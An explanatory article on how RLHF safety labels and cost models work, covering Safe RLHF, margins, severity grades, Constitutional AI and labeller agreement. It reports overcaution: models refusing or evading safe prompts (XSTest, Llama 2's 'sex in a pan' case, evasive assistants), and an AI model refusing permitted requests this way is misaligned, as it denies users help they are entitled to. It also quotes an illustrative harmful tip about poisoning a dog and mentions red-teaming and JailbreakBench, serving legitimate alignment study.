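$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

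Here $R$ is the helpfulness reward, and $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost must be. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable weight on the cost:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big(-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)\Big)$$

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. It keeps a moving average of the costs and updates the multiplier by

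$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, \big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

In the third round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.04. An average cost one point over the limit would have raised $\lambda$ by about 4% in the first update, making harm count for more. When the average falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. Updating $\lambda$ this way only makes sense if the costs have a real zero, since adding a constant to every cost would change $\lambda$.

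A policy can also meet the limit on average cost while giving a very harmful answer one time in ten. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average exactly −3.

### How well Safe RLHF worked

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran the process three times, each time collecting new responses from the latest policy and new labels for them. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the policy and added the prompts that exposed its faults.

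| Round | Cost model's ranking accuracy | Cost model's safe/unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The drop after round one probably occurred because the task became harder. Alpaca's answers tended to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, while a partly trained policy under attack produces more borderline cases. In one answer, the first-round policy both refused to name an ideal murder weapon and recommended a small concealed knife.

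Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness. These are large improvements, but Alpaca had a lot of room to improve, and the later rounds added new data and red teaming as well as more training. So the overall result doesn't show how much the cost model contributed.

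Seven variants of Safe RLHF used a fixed weight on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, instead of the adjustable multiplier. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Another variant replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier and used its output as the cost. In GPT-4's evaluations, this was much less effective at making the policy harmless, probably because training on only safe/unsafe labels doesn't teach a classifier to score poison above a sleeping tablet when both are unsafe. A policy that moves from poison to the tablet then gets little credit for it.

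Asking about harm and helpfulness separately also made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed with each other on 66.5% of safety judgements and 69.0% of helpfulness judgements, compared with 61.7% of overall preferences. They still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

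Ji and colleagues later repeated the comparison with models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Models trained on separate preferences beat the untrained model on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons for Llama 2 and 92.5% for Llama 3, against 88.6% and 86.8% for models trained on a single preference. But the models trained on separate preferences also used Safe RLHF's multiplier, while the others used ordinary RLHF, so the gain may come from either change.

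### Do comparisons swamp the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this kind of cost model has a structural flaw. A prompt with $K$ responses has $K$ safety labels but $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs. They argue that with enough responses, the rankings will outweigh the labels and cause the model to classify safe responses as unsafe.

In the paper's example, two responses are both safe, but workers always rank the second as more harmful. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. If the second has five labels, all "safe", and appears in ten pairs with the first, its fitted cost is about +0.1, so the cost model would classify it as unsafe.

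The arithmetic is right, but the loss is not the one that Dai and colleagues published. In theirs, each pair carries two label terms, one for each response. A response that appears in ten pairs has its label counted ten times, so extra pairs can't outnumber the labels. With the published loss, each pair in the example contributes

$$-\log \sigma(C + 0.9) - \log \sigma(-C)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the second response. (The label term for the first response is fixed, so it makes no difference.) The minimum is where the two pushes balance:

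$$\sigma(-0.9 - C) = \sigma(C), \quad \text{so} \quad C = -0.45$$

The second response stays on the safe side, and the number of pairs drops out entirely.

The same holds in general. When a safe response has a cost of zero, its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5. Ranking it as more harmful than a response with cost $C_1$ pushes its cost up with a strength of $\sigma(C_1)$, which is below 0.5 whenever $C_1$ is negative (0.29 in the example). Rankings among safe responses therefore can't raise a response's cost above zero. That would take contradictory judgements, such as a worker ranking a response marked safe as more harmful than one marked unsafe.

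In a second example, Pandit and colleagues report a Safe RLHF loss of over 12 for a pair that the cost model has already scored correctly. But they treat the safe response as the one that should have the higher cost, which reverses Safe RLHF's convention. With the roles corrected, the loss is about 0.44.

The worry is still partly justified. The label alone would keep pushing the second response's score further below zero, but the ranking holds it at −0.45. A real network fits its data imperfectly, so some safe responses that close to zero will end up scored above it. With a limit of −3, a response at −0.45 also counts against the policy despite being safe. And a developer who counted each label only once, however many pairs the response appeared in, would have exactly the problem that Pandit and colleagues describe.

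### Does the cost model react to keywords?

Their other criticism is that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this response unsafe.

They also used XSTest, the same set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts as the audit of HH-RLHF. Human judges counted 221 correct answers to safe prompts and 179 correct refusals of unsafe ones from the Safe RLHF policy. Under the cost model, the counts for the same responses were 18 and 14.

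That is a terrible result, but it isn't good evidence about keywords in particular. XSTest's safe prompts are written to sound dangerous, so a model would fail on them if it reacted to keywords or if it called almost everything unsafe. Another of their tests supports the second explanation. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96%.

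These figures are hard to reconcile. The cut-off may be in the wrong place for these scores, so that it flags every unsafe response and most of the safe ones. A more direct test of the keyword claim would change only the alarming words in a response, keep its meaning, and check whether the score changes.

The claim is still plausible. Models trained on HH-RLHF refused safe prompts far more often when the prompts named certain groups. As Meta added safety data, it noticed that Llama 2 became more cautious with harmless prompts, including one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". But a classifier trained on absolute labels can also learn to treat a word like "hacking" as a sign of harm if the word appears mostly in unsafe examples. Pandit and colleagues addressed this by collecting safe responses that contain sensitive words, which would presumably also help a model trained on comparisons.

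Their own system drops harm comparisons altogether. Its cost model is a version of Llama 2's chat model, fine-tuned on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. The system also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. They tested each change on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts meant to get around safety training, and had people judge the responses:

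| Cost model | Method of enforcing the limit | Safe responses | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Plain classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Plain classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

A plain classifier did better here and worse in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but the two classifiers had little in common. Pandit and colleagues started from a chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe, while Safe RLHF's cost model started from the original LLaMA, which had no such training, and used different training data. The improvement could come from the starting model, the curated examples or the absence of rankings, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

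The method is also "certifiable" only in a limited sense. The paper proves that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost close to the limit if training finds the best possible policy. Like Safe RLHF's limit, this guarantee applies to the average, not to each response. It also depends on the cost model's scores, so it offers no protection when those scores are wrong. In practice, a penalty weight of 30 brought every tested response under the limit but made many of them less helpful.

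### How much worse?

An absolute label gives each response a side of the border. A *margin* records how far apart two responses are. Meta's labellers marked each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta turned these grades into a number $m$ and subtracted it inside the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

With no margin, a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by 2 points gets a push of 0.12. With a margin of 3, the same pair gets a push of 0.73, so training keeps driving the scores apart. The sleeping tablet would end up further from the friendly word than from the rat poison if labellers expressed a stronger preference in the first comparison. Margins still don't set a zero point, because the loss uses only the difference between two scores.

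Meta tested margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades on its helpfulness reward model, and average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on the strongest preferences rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the weakest slipped from 54.5% to 54.3%. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which Meta flagged as a possible problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

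Margins can be computed from a language model's internal representations instead of being assigned by people. LEGEND, a 2024 method, finds a direction in these representations that corresponds to safety and uses the distance between two responses along it as the margin. This takes little work, but any mistakes in the model's representation of safety also affect the margins.

Margins from people are only useful if a strong preference reflects more than the annotator's mood. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset from Nvidia in which several people judged each pair of responses. They held out one person's vote, kept the cases where all the others preferred the same response, and checked whether the held-out vote agreed.

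| Average strength of the other votes (1 to 3) | Votes tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Strength predicts another person's vote, but little is left to predict once the others are unanimous. Perfect agreement across almost 4,000 votes is also unusual for judgements like these, and may partly reflect which votes the dataset's makers chose to release. The data aren't about harm, and labellers may differ more in which harms they consider serious.

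A strong preference is also ambiguous. Khorasani and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which some prompts produce noisier judgements than others:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the amount of noise for the prompt. Doubling every score and the noise leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons lack a unit of measurement as well as a zero. A confident vote could mean that the responses have very different scores, or just that the question was clear.

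Margins can sometimes fix the unit. Suppose response A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A also beats C by 1. Score differences have to add up, so A should beat C by 2. Because these margins don't add up, changing the scores can't compensate for a change of unit. The paper proves that, under its model, margins fix the unit if and only if they have a mismatch of this kind. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data meet this condition, so the paper instead estimates the noise from features that many prompts share.

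Their experiments suggest that margins alone do little for DPO. Adding fixed margins gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of 50.6% against plain DPO on 800 prompts, and gave an 8-billion-parameter model 54.8%. Also adjusting for response length and estimated noise raised the larger model's win rate to 65.3%. Another reward model judged the responses, so these win rates may not match human preferences.

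### How serious is the harm?

Margins compare two responses to the same prompt. *Severity grades* describe the harm itself, so they can in principle be compared across prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF has three:

- **Minor** harm is brief, affects individuals and needs no outside help to put right.
- **Moderate** harm usually breaks the law, and may seriously hurt individuals or have a limited effect on groups. It calls for professionals or the government to step in.
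- **Severe** harm is widespread and long-lasting, often targets groups, and needs a national or international response.

Ji and colleagues used the grades to train a model to moderate conversations. It was 93% accurate at judging whether a response was safe, but less reliable at grading severity. It correctly graded 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. Most of the others were probably given the wrong severity grade rather than labelled safe, since the model caught 94% of unsafe responses overall.

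The cost model was not trained on the severity grades. Its loss labels each response only as unsafe ($+1$) or safe ($-1$), so an insult and a plan to poison a city's water supply get the same label. A harmfulness ranking could separate them if both answered the same prompt, but they rarely would.

One way to use the grades would be to give a cost model two more imaginary borderline responses, one between minor and moderate harm and one between moderate and severe. The insult would then have to score below the border between minor and moderate harm however certain the labellers were that it was unsafe, so the cost would no longer mix up certainty with severity. That border would probably be harder to learn than the one between moderate and severe harm, because the moderation model was right only about half the time when it classified a response as a minor harm.

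## Which harm the labels track

A labeller choosing the more harmful of two responses might judge them by criteria such as severity, rudeness, usefulness to a criminal or whether they break a rule. These criteria can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

### A rude refusal and a polite tip

Suppose the user with the noisy dog next door asks how to poison the dog without getting caught. One response refuses rudely: "No. People like you are scum." The other is polite but partly answers the question: "I'm so sorry you're losing sleep. I wouldn't recommend it, but people usually hide something in food, and vets don't always test for poison."

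| Meaning of "more harmful" | More harmful response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive wording | Refusal | It insults the user |
| Usefulness to a wrongdoer | Tip | It hints at a method and at the risk of getting caught |
| Severity of the outcome | Tip | A dead dog is worse than hurt feelings |
| Likelihood of the outcome | Refusal | Most users would feel the insult, and few would poison the dog |
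| Breach of a rule | Depends on the rule | It could be "don't insult users" or "don't assist with crimes" |

A labeller could combine severity and likelihood by multiplying them. Suppose the insult upsets nine users in ten, and the tip leads to one extra poisoning per thousand users. The insult then does more expected harm unless a poisoned dog is at least 900 times as bad as an upset user. Many people would say it is, but the labellers don't know how many users would act on the tip.

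The label doesn't record any of this, so if a labeller marks the tip as more harmful, the reward model has to learn from other pairs whether the problem was the method, the dead dog or a broken rule.

### The questions labellers answered

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers no definition of harm, so they used their own. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the workers' attacks on the assistant into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, pranks, privacy and drugs. One cluster had no clear connection to harm. The workers' questions ranged from bestiality and violent crime to whether time only flows forward and what the assistant would write in alphabet soup.

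In an early version of the task, workers had to provoke the assistant and then pick its *least* harmful response. Bai and colleagues report that this confused some workers and often led to errors. Asking for the more harmful response fits better with what an attacker is trying to do.

BeaverTails replaced the open question with a list of 14 harm categories, including offensive language, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. Ji and colleagues had labellers judge the question and answer together, so a good answer to a harmful question could count as safe. Labellers could see the safety labels when they then ranked the responses, and had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one.

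The tip about the dog would presumably be unsafe under "animal abuse". If the labeller doesn't count the insult in the refusal as offensive language, the refusal is safe and must rank as less harmful. If they do, both responses are unsafe, and the list gives no guidance on which is worse.

Lists of harm categories also differ in what they cover. PKU-SafeRLHF extended the BeaverTails list to 19 categories. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes the 11 categories in HEx-PHI, a set of test prompts. HEx-PHI has categories for malware and tailored financial advice, which BeaverTails lacks, but none for animal abuse.

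A third approach defines harm by what someone could do with the text. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected harmful text from 23 recent language models and defined harmfulness as how severe and actionable the content is. By this standard, the tip is clearly worse than the insult, which is barely harmful.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the more harmful of two texts written by different models, and an automated grader called StrongREJECT scored single texts from 0 to 1. These two measures of harmfulness had a correlation of only 0.41. Chance probably lowered this figure, since the pairwise comparisons used just ten texts per model in each category. The comparisons were also difficult because the models had invented their own scenarios, so the judge might have had to weigh a detailed plan for a small fraud against a vague plan for a large one.

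Labellers may not answer the question they are given, even when it is precise. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. It tested nearly 20 ways of measuring harm on more than 3,500 prompts and responses. AI judges tended to overrate the harmfulness of empty agreement, such as "Sure, here's how" with nothing useful after it, even when instructed to treat such responses as harmless.

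### Where harm and helpfulness collide

Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe would be the most helpful response and also the most harmful. When a request is dangerous, a labeller who ranks responses by helpfulness will therefore often put them in the opposite order from one who ranks them by harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues measured how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of label scored well below chance on the other.

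A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so these models, which scored below chance, must have learned something that favored the wrong response. A likely candidate is a preference for evasive responses. "I can't help with that" is often the less harmful response to an attack but the less helpful response to a request for a recipe.

Mixing the data largely solved this, especially for larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard. If so, borderline requests should be the hardest to score, because it's unclear which standard applies.

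Helpfulness and harmfulness labels were never entirely separate. In its detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Safe RLHF showed that asking about the two separately makes labels more consistent, but the answers can still overlap.

Anthropic later changed what counted as a good answer to an attack. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The model trained only to be helpful and the one trained to be both helpful and harmless then differed much less in harmlessness than in the earlier study. The researchers attribute this to the new instruction, although they had also switched to crowdworkers from a different company.

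The new instruction may even have reversed the trend during training. In the later stages, the model trained on both kinds of data got worse in the harmlessness comparisons, probably because it was becoming more evasive. But it received steadily lower harmfulness scores from a separate scorer trained on workers' ratings of how well they had provoked an assistant. A model that evades every attack does well on that measure even though it does poorly in the comparisons.

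### Written principles in place of crowdworkers

*Constitutional AI* was partly an attempt to get rid of this evasiveness. Anthropic kept its human helpfulness labels and replaced the harmlessness labels with an AI labeller's judgements:

1. A model that had already learned from its own revised answers wrote two responses to an attack.
2. The researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random and put it, with the two responses, into a multiple-choice question. A few worked examples came first.
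3. A second language model gave a probability to each option.
4. Those probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, became the label.

One principle combines a question about which response is less harmful with an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The rude refusal and the polite tip would be hard to compare under this principle, because "ethical" favours the refusal and "polite and friendly" favours the tip.

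The labels differ from a crowdworker's in that they include a degree of confidence. If the AI labeller gives response A a probability of $p$, and $g$ is A's score minus B's, the usual loss becomes

$$L = -p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-g)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(g) = p$, or

$$g = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a label of 73%, the loss is therefore lowest at a gap of 1 point, whereas with an ordinary label ($p = 1$), a wider gap always lowers the loss.

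This helps explain a trick in the paper. When Bai and colleagues had the AI labeller reason step by step before answering, it nearly always became almost certain, and the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. With that limit, a single comparison asks for a gap of at most $\log 1.5$, or about 0.4 points. (As with Safe RLHF's costs, greater certainty doesn't mean greater harm.)

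The method produced an assistant that was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections to a harmful request. It also made the aims of training easier to inspect, because people can read 16 principles but can't read tens of thousands of labels and sum up what they reward.

However, Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger group of people should redevelop them. Because each comparison uses a principle drawn at random, the labels also depend on how many principles favour each response. Suppose 12 of the 16 principles favour the rude refusal, 4 favour the polite tip, and the AI labeller is always certain. Over many similar pairs, the refusal wins 75% of the time, and the best-fitting score gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. Adding four principles about tone that favour the tip could cut the refusal's share to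 60% and the gap to about 0.4, even though nobody had decided how harmful rudeness is compared with poisoning a dog.

Models trained too long with the method became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to adversarial prompts. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic added principles telling the AI labeller to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". It also says that much longer and more specific principles tended to work less well, which limits how precisely a developer can define harm. The AI labeller fills in the rest, and it may have leanings that no principle mentions.

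### Scoring one rule at a time

An AI labeller can also score each response separately under every rule. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 safety rules and used GPT-4 to help pick the ten most important. One is that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. Llama 3 70B then rated both responses in about 70,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF under all ten rules, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model to predict the ratings.

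Separate ratings show the conflict in the dog example. Suppose the refusal scores 0.2 on a rule against toxic language and 1.0 on a rule against dangerous help, while the tip scores 1.0 and 0.5. Someone still has to set the weights, and the result depends on them. With equal weights, the tip wins 0.75 to 0.60. If dangerous help counts twice as much, the refusal wins 0.73 to 0.67.

Li and colleagues set them by looking at how spread out each rule's ratings are. They measure the spread by entropy, $H$, which is highest when all the possible ratings are equally common. The weight of rule $k$ is

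$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is 2 by default, so more spread means less weight. The reason is empirical. Rules with more spread-out ratings were worse at predicting which response people had chosen, with a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The resulting reward model also did better on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, than versions with equal or random weights.

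These correlations are strong, but they are based on ten rules, and the explanation for them is weaker. The paper compares high entropy to random guessing, but a rule that gave every chosen response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 would have the highest possible entropy for a two-point scale and would never be wrong. The paper's proof avoids this case by assuming that a high-entropy rule doesn't rate the correct response higher.

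The weights also don't depend on how bad each kind of harm is. In the dog example, the refusal wins only if the toxic-language rule's entropy is at least 0.94 higher than the dangerous-help rule's. A rule against helping with mass poisonings could lose weight simply because its ratings vary a lot.

### What a reward model learned from the labels

HH-RLHF has no written rules to inspect, but researchers can examine what a reward model trained on it rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* with a small public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They compared it with an earlier version that had not been trained on HH-RLHF to see what the data changed.

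They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark every response in the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and sexually explicit content. They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

$$r_i = \alpha_i + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, t_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

$t_{ik}$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta_k$ is the number of points associated with that feature when the others stay the same, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the features don't explain. Each prompt has its own constant, $\alpha_i$, which absorbs the arbitrary amount that comparisons leave undetermined, so the regression only uses differences between responses to the same prompt.

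Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than otherwise identical harmful ones. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. The increase in score for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores after training imply that a harmless response would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 89% of the time, and an eloquent response would beat a plain one 69% of the time. Training on this data therefore made harm affect the score much more, but eloquence still raised it considerably.

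The harmlessness coefficient of 2.09 depends on what GPT-4 Turbo counts as harmless, which limits what we can learn from it. It leaves out some of what people would usually consider harm, because sexually explicit content and breaches of privacy were separate features with their own coefficients. We also can't tell from it whether the reward model penalises the rude refusal more than the polite tip.

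### Faulty model or faulty labels?

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. (The abstract ties this figure to pairs where AI labellers disagreed with people, but the results count it across the whole dataset.) Revel and colleagues split the pairs by how training had changed the ranking, and checked how often GPT-4 Turbo's markings supported the human label:

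| Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | AI labeller agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Came to match it | 26% | 74% |
| Stopped matching it | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched it | 18% | 34% |

The last row suggests that many of the labels are wrong. Where the reward model never learned to score the human-chosen response higher, the AI labeller also disagreed with the human about two-thirds of the time. Mismatches were also more common when the chosen response had bad features, such as explicit content, or the rejected one had good features. A worker who clicked on the wrong response would produce pairs like these.

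But both models learned from large amounts of text, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, both might favour fluent writing that a careful person would see through. The AI labeller also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of the pairs, so its agreement rates can only describe the other 27%.

Direct evidence shows that the reward model makes mistakes of its own. The researchers had another language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, then looked at the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness markings stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. The scores therefore don't track harm alone, since a positive tone can raise the score of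 a dangerous response. The effect is small, though, and can't account for most of the original 26% disagreement.

Much of the disagreement may be neither side's fault. If a Bradley–Terry model is perfectly calibrated and scores two responses 1 point apart, labellers will pick the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. Revel and colleagues found that the paired responses often had very similar scores, and that people often couldn't tell them apart either. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's own reward model matched 74% of held-out labels in their base dataset. The OpenAssistant model matched the same share with only 435 million parameters.

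Workers were also asked different questions depending on the task. Nearly three quarters of HH-RLHF comes from the helpfulness task and the rest from red teaming, but the AI labeller applied one combined standard to both. It could therefore disagree with a worker who had correctly answered the question they were asked.

Most of the mismatches therefore probably come from close pairs, with some from wrong labels and a smaller number from the reward model's bias toward a pleasant tone. New judgements of the disputed pairs, by people who can see the original question, would give a firmer answer. Until someone collects them, developers can't safely assume that a reward model that matches more of the labels is better at recognising harm, because it may also have learned the workers' mistakes.

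## How consistent the judgements are

Training treats each label as a fact about two responses. That makes sense only if the answer doesn't depend much on who gives it, on which day, or on incidental wording. Labels can be inconsistent in four ways:

- Two labellers give different answers to the same comparison. One of them may have made a mistake, but they may also understand "harmful" differently or care about different harms.
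- One labeller answers the same comparison differently on another day. Either one of the answers was a slip, or the labeller has no settled view.
- A labeller changes the answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The label then partly measures wording, and a reward model can learn to react to it.
- A labeller's answers form a cycle: A is less harmful than B, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A. No scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than itself.

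### How often labellers agree

Anthropic checked how often its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only after the crowdworkers had finished labelling. Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers called this level of agreement poor compared with similar projects.

The figure covers both helpfulness and harm, because the sample came from a test set that mixed the two kinds of comparison. More than two-thirds of the data behind that set was about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. With 320 items, the sampling error is about 5 points either way.

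Figures for harm alone are not much better. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers agreed on 66.5% of safety judgements. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge whether red-team attacks had succeeded, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. It was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker. Leaving out the attacker and reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.55. (These were ratings of whole conversations, not comparisons.)

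Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower or the labellers have more practice. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether a response committed one specific violation from a written list, and pairs of them agreed on 88.9% of 90 items. In the first two weeks of BeaverTails, disagreement about harmlessness made a large part of the rankings unusable. Ji and colleagues report that the agreement rate then rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%, while a quality-control team checked each batch. Labellers who practise this way learn to apply the same rule, even if the rule is a poor one.

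AI labellers may also agree because they share mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons of general responses, and AI labellers agreed with each other on more than 90%.

Some disagreement comes from forcing annotators to choose a winner. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of trained experts and outside annotators on 209 pairs of responses, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, with "same quality" as an option. The two groups matched on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. If people had to pick a winner for those pairs, many of the picks would be close to random, and the agreement rate would count any mismatches as disagreement.

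### A ceiling for the reward model

Noisy labels limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose every comparison has one correct answer, and two labellers each find it with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Dai and colleagues found 66.5% agreement between labellers on safety, which implies that $q$, the probability that a labeller is right, is about 0.79. Even a perfect reward model would therefore match only about 79% of the labels.

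The limit on matching labels doesn't actually require a correct answer. Let $m$ be the share of all labellers who would choose the more popular response in a comparison. Two labellers picked at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and no model can do better than always choosing the popular response, which matches a share $m$ of the labels. What does matter is how the disagreement is spread over the comparisons:

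| How labellers split | Agreement rate | Best possible match with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 to 21 on every comparison | 66.5% | 79% |
| Unanimous on 33% of comparisons, 50 to 50 on the rest | 66.5% | 66.5% |

These are the two extremes, so the ceiling is at most 79%. The cost model in Safe RLHF's first round matched 74.5% of labels. If its test labels were as noisy as those used to calculate the agreement rate, a better model could have gained at most about 4 points.

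Whether more labels would help depends on why the labellers disagree. If they make independent errors about a single truth, voting works very well. For example, if five labellers are each right 79% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) still assumes that each comparison has one hidden true preference and that each labeller has a typical pattern of errors. But if labellers disagree because they have different values, a vote only shows which view is more common among them.

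Anthropic's own check gives a reason to doubt the picture. When two labellers with accuracies $q_1$ and $q_2$ make independent errors, their agreement rate satisfies

$$2a - 1 = (2q_1 - 1)(2q_2 - 1)$$

Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed somewhat more with the crowdworkers than with the researchers, and the researchers and crowdworkers agreed least with each other. The model learned from crowdworkers' labels and probably picked up leanings that they share, which would explain why it agreed more with them. The formula assumes independent errors, so it can account for the difference only if the crowdworkers are more accurate than the researchers. That's possible, but shared leanings are a simpler explanation.

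### Asking the same person again

A direct test of a person's consistency is to give them the same comparison twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this as the standard method, but notes that it takes time and money and that repetition can make people careless. Few preference datasets include repeated comparisons.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set of comparisons by ten people, who chose between two responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, they judged 75 of the same pairs again.

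| Original choice | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 58.6% |
| All | 68.0% |

Some of the other answers may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. Even so, people repeated their own choices about as often as Safe RLHF's crowdworkers agreed with each other. For 68%, the formula above gives a $q$ of 0.80, so each person gives their usual answer four times in five. That much inconsistency could produce all the disagreement that Dai and colleagues found, even if everyone's usual answers were the same. The tasks were very different and ten people is a tiny sample, so this only shows that the explanation is possible.

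### The same request in different words

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many RLHF labels come from people who had no opinion, or who made one up on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They draw on decades of survey research in which respondents did the same. They argue that developers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine preferences.

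Their evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses during conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful), and deliberately included many borderline prompts.

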